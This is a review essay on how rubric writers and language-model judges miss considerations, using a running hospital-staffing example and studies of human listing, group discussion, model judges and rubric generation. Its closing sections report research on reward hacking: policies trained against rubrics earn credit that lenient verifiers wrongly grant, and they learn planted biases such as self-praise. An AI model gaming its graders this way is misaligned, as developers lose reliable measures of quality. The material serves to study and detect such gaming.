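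Nobody in these studies searched for an option that scored well on an incomplete list, and Bond and colleagues say they have no direct evidence that the omissions led to worse decisions. A student who forgets elective courses still chooses among existing schools, most of which offer some, whereas an optimizer could produce a school that has none.

### Which prompts lengthen a list

The 2010 paper tested several remedies. Giving people sample objectives made them overlook more of their own. In one experiment, 158 MBA students listed their reasons for choosing a school on a blank form, a form that began with four samples, or a form with headings such as "personal costs" and "professional benefits". Those who saw samples later recognized an average of 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for those given the blank form. Three of the four samples concerned reputation or ranking,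 and the researchers suggest that people anchored on what they had just read.

Students given category names as headings wrote 12.7 entries, compared with 9.2 on the blank form. Their lists were more specific, but they missed just as many relevant objectives. Categories seemed more useful as a second step. When 20 doctoral students first listed their objectives for a dissertation topic unaided and then went through a set of categories, their coverage rose from about 44% to 57%, though some of that gain may have come from having a second try.

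A larger experiment compared different ways of asking for that second try. Researchers asked 295 MBA students to list their objectives for an internship, and the students listed 6.4 on average. Each student then received one of six requests to try again. Five of the requests began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, and that the missing ones are just as important.

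| Request | Average number added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing, no warning | 0.55 | 20.0% |
| Warning, add any more | 2.77 | 87.7% |
| Warning, add at least three | 3.08 | 86.5% |
| Warning, add at least six | 3.90 | 94.0% |
| Warning, add at least nine | 4.87 | 86.7% |
| Warning, add any more, with four category names | 3.56 | 81.4% |

The warning made students add five times as many objectives. Higher targets increased the number further, although students asked for nine added only about five. Category names gave no reliable benefit beyond the warning. Students rated the importance of the added objectives at 7.23 out of 9 and their original ones at 7.28, so they weren't padding their lists to reach the target.

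These figures count new entries, which is weaker evidence than a rise in coverage. The headings in the earlier experiment also made lists longer but did not reduce omissions. Even after the prompts that worked, people who read a list of about 30 objectives found many more that mattered to them. Still, the results suggest that asking someone writing a hospital rubric "have you missed anything?" would achieve very little, and that it would work better to tell them half the list is probably missing and ask for six more items.

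### A branch for everything else

A rubric's author could try to cover the omissions with a catch-all item, such as "anything else of importance". Experiments with fault trees suggest how people treat such an item. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012) used one for a car that fails to start. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would cause. Some students saw a pruned tree, without three of the six named branches.

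People who noticed what was missing should have moved the whole share of the missing branches to "all other problems". The results below, from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), show that this did not happen. The last column is the share implied by the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Branches removed | Group | "All other" on full tree | "All other" on pruned tree | What it should have been |
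|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting, ignition, mischief | Students | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Battery, fuel, engine | Students | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Starting, ignition, mischief | Mechanics | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People moved only about 16% of the missing branches' share to "all other problems" in the first row, and about 28% in the second. They gave the rest to the branches they could still see. With the first pruned tree, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, but groups of 13 and 16 mechanics are too small to be sure.

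The instructions had even included a notice that the named categories probably didn't cover everything. That notice was vague and evidently had little effect, whereas the warning in the internship experiment specified how much was missing and how important it was.

In a second study, people who saw pruned trees also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. A short list of risks may therefore make a hospital plan look safer than a long list would. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was split into two. If rubric writers respond the same way, splitting "waiting times" into several criteria would lead them to give waiting times more weight and the catch-all item less.

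Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the low estimates: availability, ambiguity and credibility. The availability explanation is that people don't think of the missing causes. The ambiguity explanation is that they are unsure where a cause belongs and put it under a branch they can see, such as a faulty starter motor under "battery". The credibility explanation is that they trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the story behind the tree was, and separately recorded which causes people could think of, to isolate the effect of availability.

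Each explanation requires a different fix to a catch-all item. If omitted considerations don't come to mind, the judge should have to name some before scoring the item. If the criteria are ambiguous, they need clearer boundaries. Ambiguity does less harm than forgetting, though, because a judge who counts the nurses' exhaustion under "patient safety" has still considered it. If the judge wrongly trusts the author to have listed everything that matters, the judge needs to know that the rubric is incomplete.

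A catch-all item can have too little weight, and the judge can also fail to think of what it should cover. Suppose the considerations missing from a hospital rubric deserve 47% of the weight, but the author makes the same error as the students and gives "anything else of importance" 14%. A judge who doesn't think of the night shift will give both the harsh plan and the gentle plan full marks on that item, so it can't change which one wins, whatever its weight. The size of the error may not carry over, because estimating the causes of car trouble is a different task from scoring a plan.

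### Groups that discuss what everyone knows

Pooling the executives' lists worked well, but Keeney had interviewed them separately. Bond and colleagues advise members of a group to write their own lists before any discussion, because hearing other people's ideas can draw them away from their own.

A group discussion can miss the best option when members must combine facts they hold separately to identify it, a situation called a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student body president, one of whom was the best on the full information. When every member read all the information, 83% of groups chose that candidate. This fell to 18% after the researchers divided the information so that each member saw a version biased against the best candidate, although each group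 still had all the facts between them. The discussions tended to focus on facts that members already shared and facts that supported their existing preferences.

Groups are more likely to raise a fact that every member knows than one that only a single member knows, and simple arithmetic explains part of the difference. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of raising it, a group of four will raise a fact they all know 76% of the time, and a fact only one of them knows 30% of the time. A hospital committee is therefore more likely to discuss waiting times, which everyone knows about, than the night rota, which perhaps one member has seen.

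*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that mentioned more of the facts known to only one member made better decisions.

The experimenters arranged the facts so that the unshared ones would reverse the decision, and ordinary committees probably go wrong less often than these groups did. The results also apply only to groups that talk. When the models on a panel score separately, discussion can't crowd out what one member notices, but that member can still be outvoted, as the nurses' judge was over the harsh plan.

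## Tests of what model judges notice and what rubrics cover

People who listed their own objectives typically thought of fewer than half of them. A language model can write a long list in seconds, so a judge that begins by listing everyone a plan affects might miss less. Researchers have tested how much models notice, how well they draw up rubrics and what they do when criteria conflict, but none of these tests involved training a model against the judge.

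### From a list of parties to a score

SafetyAnalyst, which Li and colleagues built to screen prompts, arranges the affected parties, actions and effects in a tree. The model names the parties in its own words but chooses the effects from 15 kinds of harm and 15 matching kinds of benefit. A night nurse's chronic stress, for example, would fit under lasting emotional changes.

The harmfulness score is a sum over the whole tree:

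$$H=\sum_{\text{parties}}\;\sum_{\text{actions}}\;\sum_{\text{effects}}\gamma\,W_{\text{action}}\,W_{\text{likelihood}}\,W_{\text{extent}}\,W_{\text{immediacy}}$$

Each *W* is a weight that depends on the label, and γ reduces the weight of delayed effects and of benefits. Benefits enter the sum as negative numbers. If *H* is above zero, the system treats the prompt as unsafe.

In one example, a question about how phishing scams work scored −0.05, just on the safe side. The largest harm was damage to the victims' social standing, which added 0.21. Their financial loss added only 0.07, although phishing is usually meant to get money. The model had labelled the social harm highly likely and the financial loss moderately likely, which appears to explain the whole difference. If it labelled the night nurses' exhaustion moderately likely, that harm would also lose two-thirds of its weight.

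Three benefits, each scored at −0.13, together offset these harms. One was to chatbot users, who would learn to recognize scams. Without that benefit, the score would have been 0.08 and the system would have rejected a harmless question. Omitting a party can therefore change a close verdict. Splitting a party in two can also change it, because the formula would count "small businesses" and "large businesses" separately.

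Li and colleagues tested SafetyAnalyst on six public sets of prompts using the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. SafetyAnalyst averaged 81.2 out of 100, and the best of the other dedicated moderation systems averaged 71.7. GPT-4 averaged 81.6 without any tree, partly because it was the only system that detected some harmful requests written in cipher.

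This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of listing, because the two small models that wrote SafetyAnalyst's trees had been trained on the output of larger ones, including a version of GPT-4. Li and colleagues did not run a cleaner test, which would give one model the same prompts with and without the instruction to list affected parties, then count the parties it added and the verdicts that changed.

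They shuffled one type of label at a time to see how much the verdicts depended on it. On 960 ordinary prompts, shuffling the likelihood labels lowered the F1 score from 90.9 to 82.0, but shuffling the severity labels lowered it only to 90.7. The model had recorded how bad each harm would be, but this barely affected the score. That may be good enough for sorting harmful requests from harmless ones, but a judge of hospital plans has to distinguish minor harms, such as a tired nurse, from severe ones, such as a patient's death.

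To check the lists, Li and colleagues asked 126 online workers whether the entries were plausible, but did not require them to name missing parties. Workers who gave an opinion accepted 76.5% of the parties and 54.4% of the harms that the finished system listed.

The lengths of the lists suggest that some parties were left out. For harmful prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro named 10.7 parties on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 22.0. Workers found Claude's parties about as plausible as Gemini's (74.5% and 70.7%), so Claude's longer lists weren't just padding, though some of the extra entries may have divided one group into several.

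SafetyAnalyst can also miss harm to people the prompt mentions. One test prompt asked for a post persuading parents to feed honey to infants under 12 months old. Honey can give babies botulism, a dangerous form of poisoning, but SafetyAnalyst did not identify the physical harm to the infants.

### Features that nobody has highlighted

Most published moral dilemmas make it easy for a judge to notice what matters. They omit irrelevant details, use words such as "steal" or "lie", and end with a question that makes the choice explicit. Important details are harder to notice in a hospital plan, where the night rota may be on page 40 between the parking scheme and the catering contract.

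Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether models still notice what matters without this help. They gave six models, all released by early 2025, short stories about a person facing a choice. Each model listed up to five morally relevant features, weighted and explained them, recommended an action and said what further information would help. Lay people did the same. Other lay people, nearly 600 in each experiment, then compared pairs of answers without knowing that some came from models.

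The first experiment used 12 published dilemmas. The second used 12 new stories with more neutral language and more irrelevant detail. In one of these, Julian goes to his grandmother's eightieth birthday dinner, where she serves him grilled octopus. The story describes the candles, the silverware and the expectant relatives, and mentions that he has just read a book about octopus intelligence. The reader has to work out that the animal's capacity to suffer may matter.

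The table shows how often assessors would prefer the model's list of features to the lay person's, calculated from the strengths Kilov and colleagues estimated. A dash means there was no reliable difference.

| Model | Published dilemmas | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

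Four of the six models were better than lay people at spotting relevant features in the published dilemmas, but in the new stories none were better and three were worse. Once a model had listed some features, it did about as well as people at giving reasons for them and reaching a conclusion. The models were weak mainly at noticing and weighting features, which are also the steps where a model judge would start to neglect things.

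These differences are modest. The researchers chose the best of several lay answers for each comparison, so an ordinary person might have done worse. The new stories differed from the published ones in their irrelevant details, and the models also could not have seen them in training. The assessors may also have overlooked the same things as the people whose answers they compared. Kilov and colleagues added answers from professional philosophers to the second experiment, and the assessors judged these no better than the lay answers. The philosophers may have noticed no more than anyone else, or the assessors may not have valued what the philosophers noticed.

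### Stable lists and unstable verdicts

Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested models without using assessors. They reasoned that a competent model should list the same morally relevant features with and without a detail that leaves the moral situation unchanged. They generated 1,000 dilemmas, on subjects from family life to the treatment of outsiders, and made noisy versions by adding irrelevant details, unrelated emotional stories or old chat histories. Eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed every morally relevant feature they could find in each version.

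The researchers compared lists using a model that turns texts with similar meanings into vectors pointing in similar directions. They matched each feature on one list with the most similar feature on the other and averaged the similarities. Lists for unrelated dilemmas gave a baseline of between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. Lists for the clean and noisy versions of the same dilemma averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. Noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the content seemed to stay much the same. A far smaller model, included as a check, scored close to or below the baseline on several kinds of noise.

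That is more encouraging for judges than the 2025 results, but an average can hide the loss of one important feature. Suppose a model lists ten features for the clean version. If nine have a match of 0.9 in the noisy version, and the tenth, the night shift, is missing and has a best match of only 0.6, the score is still 0.87, which is as high as any model's average. A consideration missing from both lists doesn't lower the score at all, and Kilov and colleagues accept that a model that gave the same generic answer every time would look perfectly stable.

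The dilemmas were also easier in one respect. The researchers selected those with the most clearly moral vocabulary and then added noise around them. The noise made the relevant features harder to find but left in the words that flag them, which the 2025 stories had tried to remove. So the newer models can probably ignore clutter, but it's less clear that they would notice a relevant feature without such words to flag it.

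A judge can list the right features and still let something irrelevant affect its verdict. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put the emotional stories that Kilov and colleagues borrowed before moral questions for GPT-4.1 and three small models of 3 or 4 billion parameters. The stories, chosen from an existing database of short personal narratives, describe things like a pleasant picnic or a foul smell and have no bearing on the questions.

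On 687 questions with a clearly better answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories made every model less likely to choose that answer. The likelihood fell by an average of over 30 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B and by much less for the others. When the models judged other people's everyday actions instead, unpleasant stories made the small models harsher and pleasant ones generally made them more lenient. GPT-4.1's judgments of these actions did not change significantly, so the large effects may be a weakness of small models. But small models are attractive as judges because training requires many verdicts.

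Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made two of them more sensitive to it. Letting them reason first reduced the effect but did not remove it. In one transcript, Qwen3-4B inferred from an unrelated story about an untidy roommate that the user might be in a bad mood, and factored that into its prediction of what the user would do.

This is the reverse of neglect, because a pleasant anecdote changes the score even though it doesn't matter. A judge can make both mistakes at once, for example by rewarding a hospital plan for its cheerful opening story about a recovering patient and overlooking that the plan leaves four nurses to do the work of ten.

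### From a pool of criteria to a rubric

A judge with a written rubric doesn't have to work out for itself everything it should check, but someone has to write the rubric. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tested how well a model can write one for legal due diligence, the checks that lawyers make on a company's documents before a deal. They gave the model the task and its documents, then compared its criteria with a rubric written by experts. They developed the method on 16 tasks and tested it on four others, each with 5 to 17 documents and 58 to 73 expert criteria.

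The method searches the same documents in several ways. One process, which the researchers ran four times, proposes criteria freely. Another goes through the contracts provision by provision and identifies what each one obliges someone to do. A third follows a person, company or asset from document to document to check whether the accounts agree. A fourth starts from stated facts and checks whether the finished analysis should mention them. The last process reviews the criteria and restores figures, dates and clause numbers.

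Together these produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task, which on average included matches for 87.6% of the experts' criteria. The same model did less well when it wrote a rubric in one go. On a review of a company's governance, it covered 66.1% of the experts' criteria this way, compared with 86.4% using the full method.

Adding new kinds of search raised coverage much more than extending existing ones. Searching by provision added 10 percentage points, following entities across documents added 9 and starting from facts added 6. Asking for more criteria from existing searches added at most 1.5 points in total and filled the pool with irrelevant items. This suggests that a developer writing a rubric for a hospital plan could have the model follow one nurse through a week of the plan, then one ambulance, then one ward, instead of asking it for 50 more criteria.

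A rubric with 400 items would be slow and expensive to use, so someone has to choose among them. Karkehabadi and colleagues ranked the candidate items automatically, without access to the experts' rubric. They compared this ranking with an ideal one that used the experts' rubric to pick, at each step, the item matching the most expert criteria not yet covered.

| Criteria kept | Coverage, automatic ranking | Coverage, ideal ordering |
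|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 100 | 53.1% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

When limited to 60 criteria, about the length of the experts' own rubrics, the automatic ranking lost more than half of what the model had already found. It scores each candidate by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours in the pool, on the theory that a requirement the model keeps producing is probably a real one.

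Suppose a pool of hospital criteria includes six wordings of the waiting-time target and one item about the night rota. Each wording of the target has five close neighbours, so it ranks near the top. The rota item has no close neighbours, so it ranks near the bottom. A rubric made from the top of the list would include the waiting-time target six times and might not mention nights. Recurrence measures how often the model generated a criterion, which is a poor guide to how much the criterion matters or adds to the items already chosen.

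Having a language model choose the criteria was worse. Karkehabadi and colleagues tried having a model prune items individually and having it pick one item from each cluster of similar ones. Both methods discarded useful rare criteria, and the resulting rubrics matched the experts' less well than the unpruned pool. Karkehabadi and colleagues suggest choosing criteria jointly, so that each new item has to cover something the others don't. That would deal with the six waiting-time targets, but a rule that rewards novelty may also select odd criteria that no hospital needs to consider.

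The gap of 52.7 points at 60 criteria overstates what a better selector could gain, because the ideal ordering was made using the answers. Given 400 reasonable criteria, no method could pick out exactly the 60 that the experts happened to write. The 87.6% may also be too high, because the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, generated the criteria and decided whether they matched, with no human check. The researchers also designed the searches after studying 16 expert rubrics from the same collection, and a developer in a new field would not have such rubrics.

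Some details were missed because they weren't in the text the model received. In one of the development tasks, a fifth of the missed details required knowledge from outside the documents. The software that read the documents also sometimes dropped tables, which hid 6.3% of the content on average and 19.1% in the worst case. Restoring the tables raised coverage on one task from 68.4% to 76.3% by a stricter measure. A staff rota is usually a table, so a rubric writer could miss the night shift because the software dropped the rota.

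### What the experts left out

An expert rubric, like the students' master list, can't be used to find what the people who wrote it forgot. If the experts omitted the night shift and the model included it, the measure even counts the item as irrelevant. Experts can forget many items, as the executives did when each named only about a third of their company's agreed objectives.

The way experts write rubrics can reduce this problem. For *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions, with 20 to 43 for each. One person drafted the question and its rubric, a second went through it with the first until both approved, and a third did a final review. The criteria cover explicit requirements and implicit ones, such as mentioning a treatment's side effects even if the question doesn't ask about them. Some criteria carry negative weights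 to penalize errors and digressions.

Sharma and colleagues had people write everything because reviewers who start from a model's draft may anchor on it. But their second and third experts started from the first expert's draft, and people who see examples tend to overlook more of their own ideas. Three separate lists, merged afterwards, would probably have covered more. The experts had strong technical backgrounds and skill in designing tasks, and they worked on subjects they knew, but they were not necessarily specialists in the subject of each question.

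Two methods can find different criteria even when they use the same model. On the two legal tasks where Karkehabadi and colleagues could combine results, the single attempt covered 82.9% of the experts' criteria, the longer method covered 89.5% and the two together covered 93.4%. Someone checking an expert rubric for omissions could also ask the experts which of the model's unmatched candidates they wish they had included, since some apparent errors by the model may be criteria the experts missed.

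### Winners that the rubric does not determine

Even with a complete rubric, one answer can be better on some criteria and worse on others. Weighted rubrics like those of Gunjal and colleagues resolve this with a formula, but many rubrics just list the criteria and leave the judge to pick a winner.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, compare two example answers to the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Answer B makes one short recommendation. The rubric has four criteria: the answer names two options, mentions cost, selects one option and uses at most 12 words. A meets the first two and B the last two. If the first two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights makes B win by the same margin.

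Pan and colleagues say that a rubric supports a winner only if every weighting it allows gives the same result. Let *x* be the list of differences between the answers, with 1 where A is better, −1 where B is better and 0 where they are equal. For any set of weights *w*, A's lead is the weighted sum of these differences. The rubric supports A if the smallest possible lead is above zero:

$$\min_{w\in\mathcal{W}} w^{\top}x>0$$

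𝒲 is the set of weightings that the rubric allows. B has support if A's largest possible lead is below zero. In the campus example, A's lead ranges from −0.4 to 0.4, so neither answer has support. A judge that picks one anyway has added a value judgement, which nobody can check unless the judge states it.

To see how often judges do this, Pan and colleagues built a test called TradeoffBench, with five yes-or-no criteria such as correctness, completeness and concision. In its main version, the judges received the correct comparison on each criterion instead of the answers themselves, so they couldn't misjudge a criterion. The instructions were to pick an answer only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, to call every conflict undetermined, and not to count which answer won on more criteria.

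Pan and colleagues had six models answer without reasoning first. In 1,345 conflicts, where each answer was better on some criterion, the models picked a winner 9% to 81% of the time. They made no mistakes when one answer was at least as good on every criterion or when the two were equal, so they had understood at least part of the rule. Many of the choices changed when the researchers swapped the labels A and B. In the 577 cases where a model chose the same answer both times, it always chose the one that won on more criteria, although the instructions had banned that method.

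If a judge counts criteria, the number of rubric items affects its verdict, however important each item is. A hospital rubric might have separate items for emergency waits, clinic waits and waits for test results, but only one for night staffing. The judge would then prefer the harsh plan, which does better on waits but worse on night staffing, by three to one. A rubric writer who split waiting times into three items for clarity would have unintentionally decided the outcome.

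Reasoning almost eliminated this fault. Pan and colleagues gave three models the same rule and every possible combination of results on the five criteria. The models picked an unsupported winner in 2 of 9,720 judgements with reasoning switched on, but went back to following the majority in many cases when it was switched off. Every run included the explicit rule, so the improvement came from reasoning.

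But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol, a leading model, the full text of the answers in 200 conflicts, each in both orders. With the explicit rule, it never picked a winner. When the instructions left the trade-off unspecified, it picked a winner in 176 of the 400 presentations, even though its own notes on the criteria showed a conflict every time. In 119 of those 176, or 29.8% of all presentations, it didn't say what trade-off it had made. The two sets of instructions also asked for different output formats, which may account for some of the change.

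The model stated the trade-off more often when it judged real answers to open-ended questions, doing so in 29 of the 36 verdicts where it reported a conflict but still picked a winner. It may have explained less on TradeoffBench because the answers there are short and artificial. Most training runs save only the verdicts, so a developer would lose any explanation the judge wrote.

A single criterion can also hide a choice between meanings. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) describe how models settle on one meaning of a word that has several legitimate ones. "Harmful", for instance, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT, instead of human reviewers, to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts", a phrase from a new state law. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue from such examples and don't measure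 how often this happens, but rubrics are open to the same risk. If a criterion asks for "safe staffing", one judge may look for the legal minimum and another for nurses who aren't exhausted, and both will report only that the plan passed.

### Declaring the trade-off

One remedy is for people to decide in advance which trade-offs they would accept. Pan and colleagues tried this on 30,425 comparisons between chatbots, in which people had rated four aspects of each conversation and chosen an overall winner. No model acted as judge. A strict rule, which requires the winner to be no worse on any aspect, decided 78.0% of the comparisons and disagreed with the person's overall choice in 0.9% of those where the person had a preference.

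They then allowed any weighting that gave each of the four aspects between 0.20 and 0.40. If a chatbot wins on three aspects and loses on one, the worst case puts 0.40 on the one it lost and 0.20 on each of the others, and the chatbot still wins by 0.60 to 0.40. This settled another 2.5% of the comparisons, but the results disagreed with people in 3.9% of those.

A second version gave extra protection to the aspect combining trust, ethics and safety. Its weight could be as high as 0.55, and the others' could be as low as 0.10. If a chatbot wins on every other aspect but loses on this one, its worst-case score is 0.45 against 0.55, so the rule leaves the decision to a person. That happened in 238 comparisons. In the other 518 comparisons where three aspects favoured one chatbot and the fourth favoured the other, the rule still chose a winner. A hospital could protect night staffing in the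 same way, so that the harsh plan could never win automatically on waits, costs and the maternity ward alone.

This only works if the scores on each criterion are right for the people concerned. In a separate set of comparisons, four people had rated each pair of answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. When Pan and colleagues applied the strict rule to a person's own ratings, the result contradicted that person's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 cases. When they used the average ratings of the other three people, the figure was 28.8%. Some of this gap may arise because people who like an answer overall also rate it more highly on each criterion. The gap was almost the same when they used one other person's ratings, so averaging didn't cause it. A judge that applies a hospital's chosen trade-offs perfectly could therefore still choose wrongly for the night shift if its score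 for the rota reflected patients' opinions instead of nurses'.

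## Training a model against a fixed rubric

A rubric that covers most of what experts listed may still omit the one quality a policy learns to sacrifice, and grading answers written before training won't reveal the omission. From 2025 on, several groups used rubrics as the training reward and then tested the trained policies, with early results that favoured rubrics.

### Rubrics against a single overall score

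Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with several rewards. They tested the resulting models on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The simplest reward was a judge's overall score for each answer, from 1 to 10. The best rubric reward was also a single overall score, but the judge first read a rubric for that question. The rubric raised HealthBench scores by up to a relative 31%. It also raised accuracy by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

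A smaller experiment, which kept back 1,000 of the HealthBench conversations for testing, helps to show where the gain came from:

| What the judge read before scoring | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
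| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone helped about as much as a rubric alone, and a rubric based on a reference answer helped most. A policy trained on the full rubrics scored 37.2%, compared with 34.9% for one trained on only the essential items. This is slight evidence that covering more criteria protects quality.

The HealthBench scores may be inflated, because GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards in training and graded the answers afterwards. A policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's leniency would also have done well on the test. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which doesn't have this problem because its questions have known answers.

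In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had the model they were training write two answers to each instruction, and a larger model scored both against a checklist. They then used direct preference optimization, which makes the better answer of each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. For comparison, they chose the better answer with reward models that other developers had trained to predict people's preferences, or with the same larger model without a checklist.

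On FollowBench, a test of instructions with several constraints, training with checklists raised the share of answers that met every constraint from 71.4% to 75.3%, while training with a single score from the same judge lowered it to 70.3%. Checklists were the only method that improved results on all five benchmarks, although one reward model did much better on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat.

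In one example, the task was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge's single score was 100 out of 100 for both a correct translation and a jumble of fragments in several languages. With a checklist, the judge gave the correct translation 95 and the jumble 0.

This training put little optimization pressure on the checklists, because the judge scored only answers that the policy had written before training. Even so, in early runs the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added a requirement against off-topic content to every checklist.

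### Separating a lenient judge from an incomplete list

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, some of whom had worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, published the most detailed study of how rubric training goes wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using rubrics from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models.

They used two verifiers, the judges that decide whether an answer meets each criterion. The weak one was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. On medical answers, the weak verifier agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of criteria, and the strong one on 92%. Weak verifiers are common partly because they are cheap, and training requires a lot of grading. A medical run made five passes through 12,519 prompts, with 16 answers to each prompt on each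 pass, so the verifier graded about a million answers.

A rising training score can be misleading because the verifier fails or because the rubric omits something, and the researchers used a separate comparison to detect each problem. For verifier failure, they had the panel grade the same answers against the same rubric in place of the training verifier. For omissions, they had the panel grade without the rubric.

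In the hospital example, the panel would probably catch a verifier that accepted "flexible night rota" as proof of adequate staffing. If the rubric didn't mention nights, only judges working without the rubric might object to the harsh plan.

### Credit that stronger judges reject

The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit, and calculated how much of that new credit was wrong:

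$$E_t=\frac{\sum_{c\in R_t} w_c}{\sum_{c\in N_t} w_c}$$

*E<sub>t</sub>* is the exploitation rate at check *t*, and *w<sub>c</sub>* is the weight of criterion *c*. *N<sub>t</sub>* is the set of criteria, across all prompts, that the training verifier credits at check *t* but did not credit at the previous check. *R<sub>t</sub>* is the set of criteria in *N<sub>t</sub>* that all three panel members mark as failed.

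Suppose a policy has just earned credit for three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel members reject the first, two reject the second, and none rejects the third. The exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%, because credit counts as exploited only when all three members reject it. The true share of wrong credit may therefore be higher.

Under the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak medical verifier about as much as the 7-billion-parameter policy did.

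The rate could rise even if the policy's exploitation of the verifier did not. At every check, some criteria change from failed to passed by chance, and these make up a larger share of the new passes as real improvement slows. But the scores in the weak medical run also diverged. The training verifier's score kept rising, while the panel's rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36. *Rubric Dropout*, a later study of a remedy, avoids the problem of chance passes by tracking the share of all criteria that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects.

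To learn what the verifiers were getting wrong, the researchers had a model classify all 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. They found three kinds of failure:

| Failure | Share | What it might look like in a hospital plan |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for ten night nurses and cover for sickness, and the plan has only the cover |
| Treating something implied as if it were stated | 34.6% | The plan promises "excellent care at all hours", and the verifier infers that nights have enough staff |
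| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a limit on consecutive nights, and the plan discusses staff well-being |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. A better verifier therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often, and a rubric writer could prevent some of them by splitting compound criteria.

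### How quickly policies find a planted bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows beforehand which errors a judge will make, so it is hard to say when a policy has found one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting a bias themselves. In their environment, called CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against a rubric and another checks only for the planted feature. The reward is

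$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{unbiased}}+\alpha\,b$$

where *b* is 1 if the answer contains the feature and 0 otherwise. The bonus α was 0.5 in the main runs. The feature was a set of particular words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself or a specific layout.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with one bias at a time on two sets of tasks. They counted a bias as found once the bonus was clearly raising the reward and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. The table shows how many training steps that took.

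| Planted bias | Following instructions | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Not found | 68 |
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Specific layout | 301 | Not found |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

Training reinforces only behaviour that the policy already produces occasionally. The policy never found two of the eight biases, and Wang and colleagues suggest this was because the behaviour they rewarded was rare on those tasks. It generally found the other six sooner if the rewarded feature already appeared in good answers. In the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, whereas particular words and blessings were about equally common in both. Six runs are too few to establish this pattern firmly, but it held when the researchers varied the bonus.

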